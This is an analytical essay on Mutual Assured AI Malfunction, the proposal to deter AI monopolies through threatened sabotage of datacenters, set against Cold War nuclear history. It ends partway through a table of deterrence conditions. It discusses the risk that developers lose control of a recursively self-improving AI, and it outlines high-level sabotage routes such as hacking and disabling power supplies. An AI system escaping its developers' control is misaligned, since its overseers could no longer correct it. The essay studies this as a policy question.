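# Nuclear precedents for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal to deter AI monopolies by threat of sabotage

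## What the proposal claims and which nuclear events it cites

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence. Any government that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by means ranging from covert hacking to missile strikes on datacenters, the large buildings full of specialised chips where developers train AI systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in March 2025 in the policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being struck first. "Malfunction" refers to the sabotaged project, not to AI systems attacking one another.

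Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. They define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and propose a three-part strategy for it: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed published in Time the week the paper was released, urged governments to track AI chips much as they track uranium. Competitiveness covers economic and military strength, including the ability to make chips outside Taiwan. The critics most relevant here have raised few objections to either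 of these two parts. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, endorse both and object instead to deterrence, the part that contains MAIM and draws on nuclear history.

### Terms from nuclear strategy

A first strike opens a nuclear war, usually to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. A state has a secure second strike if enough of its forces would survive such an attack to devastate the attacker in return, which is why nuclear powers put missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. When both sides have a secure second strike, neither can win by striking first, so MAD holds.

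Deterrence discourages an act by changing what the other side expects to follow from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act. For example, an invader may take a province but will lose its own capital. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, so there is little point in trying. MAD works by punishment, while MAIM, at least in its milder forms, works by denial, since a state whose AI project is sabotaged need lose only that project. A red line is the act that a deterring state says will trigger its response.

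A preventive attack, such as bombing a half-built reactor, aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack aims to forestall a blow that the attacker believes is imminent. The textbook case of pre-emption is Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near the border, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. Writers on MAIM use both words for the same thing. The paper's abstract uses "preventive sabotage" and the *Time* op-ed uses "preemptive sabotage", although "preemptive" does not fit well when a project might yield superintelligence only in a year's time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in effect defend "preemptive", because they expect powerful states to regard a rival's sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. Adam Khoja is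 a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which also funds AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the essay.

### Why a lead in AI would invite sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors begin by supposing that a developer has built an AI that can do AI research as well as a world-class human. The developer runs 10,000 copies, each working at 100 times human pace, which is nominally the labour of a million researchers. Progress would speed up by much less, because the copies would have to wait for experiments to run on a limited stock of chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors suppose a tenfold speedup, which would still fit a decade of AI development into one year. They call the process an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design the next generation of AI, which designs the one after that, with no human researcher in the loop. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from research in which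 people use AI as an assistant. They add that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead for this to matter. They say the United States led China by about six months between 2022 and 2025, and that capabilities grew at a manageable pace. A commenter on their essay accepts that a small gap would give neither side much reason to attack, but points out that a recursion could turn a small gap into a large one. Suppose the leader begins a recursion at tenfold speed while its rival is six months behind and moving at the ordinary pace. When the rival reaches the leader's starting point six months later, the leader will be five years of ordinary progress ahead. This holds only if the tenfold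 speed lasts and the rival cannot catch up by theft. Wildeford and Delaney think China very likely could steal a model by copying its weights, the file of numbers that make up a trained system. The commenter says such a theft is arguably a maiming attack (the paper's term for any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project), since it narrows the gap.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* states the dilemma in its simplest form: a state that builds superintelligence will either keep or lose control of it, and its rivals are in danger either way.

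If the state keeps control, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect it to gain what they call a strategic monopoly, power so great that it cancels other states' nuclear deterrents and leaves them at its mercy. They worry that AI could undermine the secure second strike. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast for the legal site Lawfare (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave examples: AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, AI that tracks mobile missile launchers, or a breakthrough in missile defence. Any of these could let one side strike first and survive the retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any particular weapon than on how fast a state with far better AI could invent and field new ones.

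Wildeford and Delaney answer that nuclear states could probably harden their forces against such methods and keep a credible second strike without leading in AI. Nobody can settle this in advance. The argument for MAIM depends instead on whether rival governments find the danger credible enough to act on, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely and judge it competently. But he also notes that more of the influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. A government that shares that scepticism has no reason to risk a war over a datacenter.

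If the state loses control, the danger extends to everyone, including its own citizens and allies. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think developers might lose control of a recursion. This danger has no close counterpart in the atomic monopoly, since Stalin had little reason to fear that the United States would lose control of its bomb, though he had reason to fear the bomb itself. The risk of lost control also gives a state grounds to sabotage a rival whose intentions it trusts completely. Hendrycks allows that other states might tolerate a project that was multilateral or came with clear terms for sharing the benefits.

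The threat of sabotage also depends on how exposed AI projects are. Hendrycks says that nobody could hide a trillion-dollar datacenter in the desert from satellites, or conceal the sudden disappearance of several hundred top researchers. He suggests that an undiscovered flaw in Slack, the messaging software that AI companies use, would be enough for a foreign intelligence service to read most of what goes on inside them. Delaney, a critic of MAIM, concedes much of this and thinks American projects probably lack the security to stop China from following their technical progress.

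The case for sabotage is similar. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could try to fix these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from the AI race. Hendrycks thinks missile strikes would be "pretty needless", since an attacker could instead disable the power plant that feeds a datacenter.

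Together, these steps imply that governments will threaten to sabotage a rival's project when they see it approaching superintelligence, and that they will have the means to do it. A government tempted to race for a monopoly can foresee this, so it should expect to lose its investment and may decide not to try. In the ideal case, that expectation is enough to deter it and no sabotage takes place.

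### The alternatives its authors reject

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not believe that a voluntary moratorium would hold. Hacking skill, for example, might prompt a pause, but militaries also want it. Without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the point in a way that leaves more room for treaties. They argue that wary rivals might agree to stop if they could detect and end violations, and that the threat of sabotage could give them a way to do so. The idea of backing a moratorium with force predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international halt to frontier AI whose signatories would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter". His proposal starts with an agreement that states then enforce, whereas MAIM can start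 without one as long as rivals fear one another.

The other target is the plan for an American "Manhattan Project", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made it the top recommendation, and The Washington Times (2024) quoted the commission's call for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hendrycks and his co-authors describe this as a plan to build superintelligence. That is a stronger term than the commission used, but the commission defined AGI as systems as good as humans "or better", which could include superintelligence. The idea was still current when their paper came out. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported that Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, had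 just spoken of "the start of a new Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win the AI race.

They object by applying the MAIM argument to the United States. They say a crash programme succeeds only if rivals "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the death of everyone), and they see no reason why China would do either. Hendrycks also gave Frazier and colleagues a more practical reason. The plan had assumed that the United States could extend its lead, but by early 2025 the two countries were too close to rely on that.

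### A description of the world or advice about it

Hendrycks and his co-authors are inconsistent about whether MAIM exists yet. They write in their paper's abstract that it "already describes" the position of the AI powers, in the summary that those powers are "already approaching" it, in the introduction that it "could emerge", and in the answers to frequently asked questions that it "may soon exist". According to the *Time* op-ed, MAIM "will become the default regime" once nations recognize the possibility.

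The claim that MAIM already exists is stronger on vulnerability than on deterrence. AI projects probably are easy to spy on and damage, as even Delaney partly grants. But deterrence also needs a government that holds back because it expects an attack, and nobody has identified one. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later", and that he did not think the idea was on China's radar. A reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter passed on the writer Robert Wright's point that if the forecasts of fast progress are right, a rational adversary of the United States should have started its sabotage already. The absence of visible attacks does not support the claim that a deterrence regime is in force. It does not refute MAIM either, because MAIM predicts threats against a bid for dominance and is compatible with a good deal of ordinary AI development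 before that.

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs two claims, one about how states will behave and the other about how they should, and they assess only the first. A commenter defending the paper conceded that this "could have been clearer" and separated the two. The descriptive claim is that advanced AI requires huge concentrations of computing power, that states can watch and cripple such projects, and that they have reason to do so when a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control. The commenter calls these present conditions "fortunate". The advice is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability when technology or policy begins to erode it, which could happen if developers learned to train AI on scattered machines or moved their work into secret or fortified sites. A state could impose some of the conditions alone, for instance by threatening to sabotage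 a large underground datacenter during construction, but others would need the consent of both sides.

The proposal's forecast and its advice can be checked against history separately, because either could fail without the other. States might threaten sabotage as predicted and still end up at war, or they might ignore the danger until too late even though the advice was good. Hendrycks and Khoja separate the two more firmly than the original paper did. They call the default "unstructured preemption", in which frightened governments attack early or by mistake, and they present MAIM's recommendations as the way to make the situation more stable. They want governments to agree on an escalation ladder (an ordered list of hostile acts, from mild to extreme), discuss red lines, open datacenters to inspection and refrain from fortifying them.

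Hendrycks and his co-authors deny in the FAQ that they advocate attacks, but they do advocate being ready to carry them out. The *Time* op-ed calls on the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and to make clear that destabilising AI projects "will provoke retaliation". Supporters of nuclear deterrence similarly spent decades building weapons they hoped never to fire. This position is coherent as long as the threat works.

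### The nuclear precedents

Hendrycks has played down the parallel with MAD. He said in the Lawfare interview that he chose the acronym largely "to allude to" it, and Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison "pedagogical" and say the real argument rests on the features of AI itself. This is fair for the claims about hardware, since the difficulty of hiding a datacenter can be shown without Cold War history. But no state has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so the prediction that a state would threaten sabotage and its rival would back down has to draw on what states did when their enemies were close to getting the bomb. The table lists the nuclear events and practices that MAIM's proponents cite.

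| Nuclear precedent | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|
| The American atomic monopoly, which lasted about four years | A lead in a decisive technology does not last, and a balance takes its place |
| Mutual assured destruction | Rivals hold back from a bid for supremacy when they expect a ruinous response |
| The Manhattan Project | A secret crash programme is the wrong model for AI, because rivals would see it and react |
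| Proposals for preventive nuclear war | Fear of a rival's future power can push people towards extreme measures |
| Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges | A state can covertly sabotage a rival's strategic programme |
| American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme | States act before a dangerous capability exists, without waiting for an attack |
| "City avoidance", the aiming of nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities | Keeping likely targets away from people limits the damage if deterrence fails |
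| The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed inspection flights over members' territory | Rivals will give up some secrecy for the sake of stability |
| The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences | Rivals can agree to remain vulnerable to one another |

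## How the American atomic monopoly ended and mutual destruction took its place

Hendrycks and colleagues write that one nation's pursuit of a nuclear monopoly "eventually gave way" to mutual assured destruction, and that governments came to accept that a bid to dominate all opposition could provoke an attack. The change took about twenty years. The United States had the only atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. For roughly a decade after that, American bombers could have done far more damage to the Soviet Union than Soviet bombers could have done in return. Mutual destruction became assured only in the 1960s, when each country could count on ruining the other after absorbing a first strike.

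### What the monopoly could do

The American arsenal was tiny at first, and two published counts of it differ. The lower comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the higher from Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of American historical statistics. The Soviet numbers are estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of an Indian disarmament coalition.

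| Year | US bombs, lower count | US bombs, higher count | Soviet bombs, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

The two American counts probably disagree less than they seem to. Alternating between the lower and higher counts from 1948 onwards gives 50, 110, 170, 235, 299 and 369, an increase of 60 to 70 bombs each time. This would make sense if the lower counts were for the end of June, when the federal fiscal year then closed, and the higher ones for the end of December. Both may overstate the early arsenal, since in the first months of 1947 the country probably had the parts for about seven bombs and no complete weapons.

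*A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reports that TROJAN, the U.S. war plan in force in early 1949, called for 133 atomic bombs. The plan covered a war in the fiscal year that began in July 1948, and neither count shows that many bombs for 1948. The targets were some 70 Soviet cities, which the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, expected to attack within about 30 days.

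The secretary of defense wanted to know what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. A committee of officers under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon answered in May 1949 with *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*. Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated that the bombing would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender. They thought most Soviet citizens would take the bombs as proof of what their government had told them about the West, and would fight harder. They also judged that the Red Army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East "would not be seriously impaired", though fuel shortages would slow it later.

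The committee's figures assume that every planned bomb arrived, because its instructions left out the chance that bombers would fail to get through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, still thought the report somewhat gloomy. They added that the oil industry would suffer much more than the average and that recovery would be slow. They called the psychological findings "informed opinions". Even so, nobody involved claimed that the bombs alone would win the war. OFFTACKLE, a later plan, raised the number of target areas to 123, but at one point the Air Force had enough reconnaissance to bomb only 60 of them.

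Harmon and his colleagues still wanted to use the bomb early and in the largest possible numbers, because it was the only way to do serious damage quickly. But the bomb fell well short of giving the United States command over the Soviet Union. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, during the American monopoly. That July, Harry Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, telling officials who wanted the transfer that "this isn't a military weapon."

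The monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was therefore much weaker than the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear from AI. They can fairly answer that superintelligence would be more than a single new weapon, since they expect it to speed up all later military invention. But that difference also limits what they can take from the precedent, because the United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union in those years and so never had the kind of power MAIM is meant to prevent.

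### How it ended

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, saw within months of Hiroshima that the American atomic monopoly was "bound to be short-lived." *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946) asked what armed forces would be for once several countries had the bomb. Until then, the main job of the American military establishment had been to win wars. Brodie wrote, "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

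Brodie's reasoning became the foundation of nuclear deterrence. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, had described it as a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. A country that expected to lose its own cities would gain little from destroying its enemy's cities a few hours or days earlier. A good chance of retaliation, or even a belief in a good chance, would be enough to deter an attack, because "the prediction is more important than the fact." Having more bombs would not matter much, since the side with fewer could still inflict incalculable damage. He concluded that the most urgent military task was to make sure that the United States could strike back after an attack.

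A monopoly was the most obvious exception to this logic, since its owner did not have to fear retaliation in kind. Brodie thought other countries could tolerate the American monopoly for the moment, mainly because Americans were so visibly tired of war. He worried more about a future monopoly that nobody knew about. If governments agreed to ban atomic bombs and one of them secretly cheated, perhaps only out of fear that the others were cheating too, the result would be "one of the most disastrous imaginable" for peace. The danger MAIM is meant to address is much closer to this than to the American monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors distrust an unverifiable pause in AI development for a similar reason. Brodie's proposed remedy was safeguards that worked almost perfectly, rather than sabotage.

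The American monopoly ended because the Soviet Union built its own bomb. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American offer to put atomic energy under international control, had failed, and the United States had not acted on proposals to attack the Soviet Union before it could catch up. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project stole designs that helped Soviet scientists copy the American weapon. The spies did not stop the American project or, as far as anyone knows, try to. The United States did not disable the Soviet project either.

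MAIM predicts that a state will respond to a rival's bid for monopoly by sabotaging the rival's project, but Stalin responded to the American monopoly by building his own bomb. This is a serious gap in the analogy. In an AI race that followed this precedent, China would steal or build its own superintelligence, and the balance would come from both sides having one rather than from each being able to sabotage the other's project. The shift from monopoly to MAD does show that a rival will go to great lengths to avoid being left behind, as MAIM assumes, but it offers no evidence that the rival will do so through sabotage.

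Hendrycks and his co-authors have a reason to expect a different response this time. The Soviet Union had four years to catch up with an opponent whose bombs could not yet defeat it. An intelligence recursion might not leave a rival enough time to catch up, and a government that foresaw this might decide it had to act before the leader finished. This argument is plausible, but it depends on a forecast about AI that would make the AI case unlike the nuclear one.

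### The long American lead

After the Soviet test, the United States still had a large lead, with hundreds of bombs to the Soviet Union's handful. On the CNDP figures, the United States had about 3,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 200 by 1955, and about 20,400 and 1,600 in 1960. Curtis LeMay, who headed the Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, meant to use this lead against the Soviet air force. In a speech that Burr summarises, LeMay described plans for an immediate attack on 954 targets, including bombers, their bases and weapons stores. He believed the real deterrent to professional soldiers was the prospect of losing their long-range nuclear forces, and he expected that the side that destroyed the other's could impose its will.

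The attack had also become far more powerful since TROJAN. A later study by the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG) estimated that it would cause the "total loss" of 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities, but found no way to calculate whether the survivors would go on fighting.

This was the period when the United States could most plausibly have struck first and survived the retaliation. No single year marks its end, but the hydrogen bomb shortened it. In 1952 Brodie, by then at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research organisation, judged with two colleagues that if both sides used the new weapons on cities, the outcome would be close to "national suicide for both sides". The Soviet Union tested its own hydrogen bomb soon afterwards, so even a few bombers that survived an American first strike became a grave danger.

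By the summer of 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had little confidence that a first strike would disarm the Soviet Union. They calculated that a full American attack would kill about 108 million people there, but that a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42 percent of Soviet strategic attack forces. Planners also considered a Soviet first strike. In February 1962 the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* estimated that a surprise Soviet attack on both military and urban targets would lead to a war that killed 75 million Americans, 115 million Western Europeans and 65 million Soviet citizens.

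### Making retaliation secure

A large arsenal does not guarantee retaliation, because an enemy may destroy it on the ground. Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND analyst, made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which reached a wide readership through the journal *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. He stressed the difference between being able to strike first and being able to strike second, writing that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." He was arguing against the view that nuclear weapons had already abolished war between the great powers.

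He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force:

1. It must run safely in peacetime at a cost the country can afford.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. Its bombers or missiles must have the range to reach enemy territory and finish their mission.
5. They must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. They must destroy their targets despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

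An attacker could study all six conditions that a retaliatory strike depended on and aim at the weakest. Wohlstetter calculated that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had ten bombers, any one bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving, even if all ten were kept at separate places in extremely strong shelters. He was answering a journalist's claim that ten bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter such an enemy. Public testimony from 1956 showed that the average Strategic Air Command bomber flew 31 hours a month, about four percent of the time, and that some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people believed instead that a third of the command's bombers were in the air and ready to fight at any moment.

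He thought new missiles would help but warned against treating them as a cure. The estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 to some $2 million in eight years. Ballistic missiles on the ground were also vulnerable, although enthusiasts had lately described them as naturally invulnerable. He believed deterrence in the 1960s would be "the product of sustained intelligent effort", and that the United States might lack deterrence at some critical moments.

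The hardware that eventually met most of his conditions was already in development. A Navy study of the late 1950s concluded that a nuclear-powered submarine was the only missile launcher that was sure to survive in small numbers. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, backed a fleet of 41 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each, or 656 in all. The Air Force added 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos hardened against blast. During the Kennedy administration, General Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was still warning in his *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* that American forces could not yet hold back a secure reserve.

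The Soviet Union followed a few years later. In late 1966 the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* estimated that it had 168 to 218 intercontinental missile launchers in hardened sites and would have 465 to 550 by 1968. McNamara attributed the hardening partly to Soviet fear of an American first strike, and he advised American planners to take account of it. Although the Soviet Union was behind, it thus secured its ability to retaliate by protecting its own weapons, and did not have to stop the United States from building more.

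### McNamara's arithmetic

Once retaliation looked feasible, McNamara had to decide how much retaliation was enough. In September 1963 he told General Maxwell Taylor, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the force "essential to deterrence" was one that could destroy the Soviet Union "as a viable society", which he defined as a "30% loss of population and 50% loss of industrial capability". He wanted separate estimates of the extra forces needed to limit damage to the United States and of those needed for a full first strike, if anyone could show that a first strike was worthwhile and attainable.

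The study that followed went to Lyndon Johnson that December. It did not endorse a first-strike force, because McNamara judged that one was not feasible for the second half of the decade. The Air Force wanted 250 or 750 more Minuteman missiles than the 1,000 he recommended, and he replied that they would not significantly improve the outcome of a war.

Officials later lowered the population threshold to between 20 and 25 percent and kept the industrial one at 50. The State Department's *Editorial Note* draws on the recollections of two men who worked in McNamara's systems analysis office. It says that if 100 warheads of one megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT) reached the Soviet Union, they would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Doubling the attack to 200 warheads raised those shares only to 21 and 72 percent. Each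 additional warhead did less additional damage, and the threshold was roughly at the point where further spending would add little.

McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) set out the public doctrine of "assured destruction", defining it as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after a surprise attack, so that the aggressor's society would be "no longer viable in twentieth-century terms". McNamara said that 400 weapons would do this to the Soviet Union and that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. The total American stockpile peaked that year at 31,255 warheads, according to the Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010).

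The arsenal exceeded the threshold by so much that the threshold can hardly explain its size. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, calls all such totals arbitrary and attributes much of the growth to rivalry between the Army, Navy and Air Force. McNamara's formula was mainly a way to tell the generals in budget arguments that they had enough weapons.

Destruction became mutual once the United States also faced heavy losses. In the 1966 memorandum, McNamara estimated that Soviet weapons surviving an American first strike with the forces already planned would kill 28 percent of the American population in 1971 and 24 percent in 1976, around 50 million people in either year. He considered a much larger programme of missile defences and counter-strikes to keep American deaths very low, but rejected it as very expensive and "probably infeasible". This is the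 best evidence that the standoff Hendrycks and his co-authors describe existed by then, because a defence secretary with every reason to look for a way out found none he could recommend.

### Whether Washington accepted it

Although the United States could not escape the danger of mutual destruction, a group of American political scientists argues that it never agreed to live with it. In their view, Washington kept looking for ways to destroy Soviet nuclear forces before the Soviets could use them, a strategy known as counterforce.

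Austin Long and Brendan Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), described a long and costly American intelligence effort to follow Soviet missile submarines at sea and locate mobile launchers on land. They thought it had worked better than most scholars realised. Green's book *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) extended the argument to arms control, which he saw as another way Washington sought an advantage. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had argued in *The End of MAD?* (2006) that the United States by then had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) they concluded that a nuclear stalemate can be reversed, and that states compete hard because they know this.

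The documents that Burr collected support much of this. In 1961 McNamara rejected "minimum deterrence", the idea that a modest submarine force aimed at cities would be enough, because he wanted to be able to hit Soviet military targets too. A year later, McNamara's *"No Cities" Speech* (1962) said that the aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces and spare its civilians. He soon stopped making this argument in public, but the military continued to target Soviet forces. In 1964 Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who advised the Pentagon, called attacks on enemy missile silos "the most obvious" use for a new device that let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. Testing began by 1968. Presidents Carter and Reagan later ordered more selective war plans, which makes little sense if the force's only purpose was to devastate Soviet society.

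Defenders of the older account reply that MAD was never mainly a policy. Robert Jervis, in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), treated it as a condition that leaders could dislike or try to evade but could not change. On this view, the Pentagon's choice of targets does not matter, so long as enough Soviet weapons would have survived an American first strike to make it disastrous. Norris reaches a similar conclusion about the arms race as a whole, writing that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American technical lead and that the superiority those leads gave "could never be sustained or taken advantage of".

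For the 1960s, the official estimates support Jervis and Norris. Under both the Joint Chiefs' 42 percent estimate and McNamara's 28 percent estimate, an American first strike would have left the United States in ruins. War plans are also weaker evidence of what presidents believed than they appear. According to Burr, the officers who wrote them in Nebraska had little civilian supervision and worked without regard to presidential guidance. Through the early 1960s they assigned a target to every weapon the services supplied, so their target lists may reflect habit as much as a search for victory.

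The 1970s and 1980s are harder to judge because much of the record of nuclear planning is still classified. Long and Green rely on evidence about submarine tracking and other secret programmes from those decades. The effort seems to have been too large and too persistent to explain by habit alone. But no president acted on it, and even a capability that might have destroyed most Soviet missiles would have left it uncertain what the rest would do. On the present evidence, American leaders behaved as though they could not win a nuclear war, but kept funding programmes that might one day let them win one. The word "accepted", which Hendrycks and his co-authors use, therefore describes how these leaders behaved better than it describes what they spent money on.

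### What each reading implies for MAIM

If Green, Long, Lieber and Press are right, the fear behind MAIM becomes more realistic, because a government has already spent decades trying to find the other side's submarines and mobile missiles, and far better AI could help it succeed. A stable standoff also becomes less likely. States that worked so hard to escape one form of mutual vulnerability would probably try to escape another by burying, scattering or hiding their datacenters. The paper does say that MAIM would need deliberate upkeep, but this history suggests that at least one party would be working against it.

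It also suggests that a threatened state has options other than sabotage. Moscow responded to the American search for its weapons by hardening silos, deploying mobile launchers and keeping submarines close to home, rather than by sabotaging the American programmes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect that states which feared for their deterrents in the AI era might give more officers the authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. Either would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

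If Jervis and Norris are right, mutual vulnerability is more durable than its critics think. It outlasted thirty years of well-funded efforts to escape it, because a small surviving force could still do intolerable harm. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also depends on both sides remaining vulnerable, so this record is encouraging if datacenters stay as hard to protect as cities were. But a nuclear deterrent that survived the Cold War might also survive a rival's lead in AI, which would remove much of the reason to attack the rival's datacenters. In that case, Goldstein and Salib argue, the winner of the AI race would not rule the world. It could prevail in proxy wars, and the loser would have less influence abroad, but the loser could still defend its own territory. Few governments would risk war with a nuclear power to avoid that outcome.

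The danger that a developer might lose control of its AI would remain, since no deterrent protects against it. On this reading, that danger would have to be the main justification for sabotage.

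## Retaliation after an attack and sabotage before one

Under mutual assured destruction, a state can expect devastating retaliation if it launches nuclear weapons, whereas under MAIM it can expect sabotage for building a dangerous AI system, before it has attacked anyone.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | A nuclear power thinking of striking first | A state whose AI project could give it a strategic monopoly or escape its control |
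| Forbidden act | Launching a nuclear attack | Carrying on with the project |
| Threat | Destruction of the attacker's society | Loss of the project, with attacks on other assets as a last resort |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response achieves | Very little, since the damage is done | Removal of the danger, if it works |

The last row shows one advantage of MAIM. Nuclear strategists had to explain why anyone should believe the threat of retaliation, since a president whose country lay in ruins would gain nothing by ruining the Soviet Union as well. Sabotage of an AI project has an obvious purpose. But the government that orders it still has a country to lose if the other side retaliates, which makes its threat harder to believe for a different reason.

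### The parallel in the original paper

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare MAD and MAIM in a two-part diagram. One part begins with the United States and the Soviet Union developing nuclear weapons, and the other with the United States and China starting to develop powerful AI. The diagram labels mutual disarmament "unstable" in both parts, along with a nuclear first strike by either superpower and a bid for dominance by either AI power. Only MAD and MAIM are labeled "stable". Mutual destruction appears as an outcome in both parts, but only the AI part includes a sabotaged American or Chinese project. According to the caption, MAIM would exist alongside MAD without replacing it.

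The diagram therefore equates a bid for AI dominance with a nuclear first strike, although the bid is an attempt to build a weapon rather than use one. MAD discouraged the use of nuclear weapons but never stopped anyone from building them. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that MAD "once restrained the nuclear arms race", yet the American stockpile grew until 1967 and the Soviet one kept growing into the 1980s.

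Wildeford and Delaney also make this distinction, arguing that a state can live with its enemy's nuclear weapons and need respond only to a launch. They add an exception for countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers, for which building a bomb is itself the offence. This exception is a much closer match for MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja use it when they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

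The paper's account of the Cold War contains the same confusion. It says nations came to accept that a bold attempt to dominate all opposition "risked drawing a preemptive strike", but MAD depends on the fear of retaliation after an attack. The United States had about sixty times as many bombs as the Soviet Union in 1950 and nearly thirteen times as many warheads in 1960. The Soviet Union responded by building more weapons and protecting them, rather than attacking to end the imbalance.

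The paper gives the usual account of MAD, in which nuclear rivals concluded that "attacking first could trigger their own destruction". In this account, a state refrains from attacking because it fears a counter-attack. MAIM depends on fear of an attack stopping a state from building the AI in the first place, and the history of MAD provides little evidence about whether that would happen.

### Seven conditions for nuclear deterrence

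Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions they think make MAD work. They judge that MAIM fails four of them and are uncertain whether it meets the other three.

| Condition | Why it holds for nuclear weapons | Verdict on MAIM | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear launch is unmistakable | Fails | AI advances in small steps, and none is the obvious trigger |
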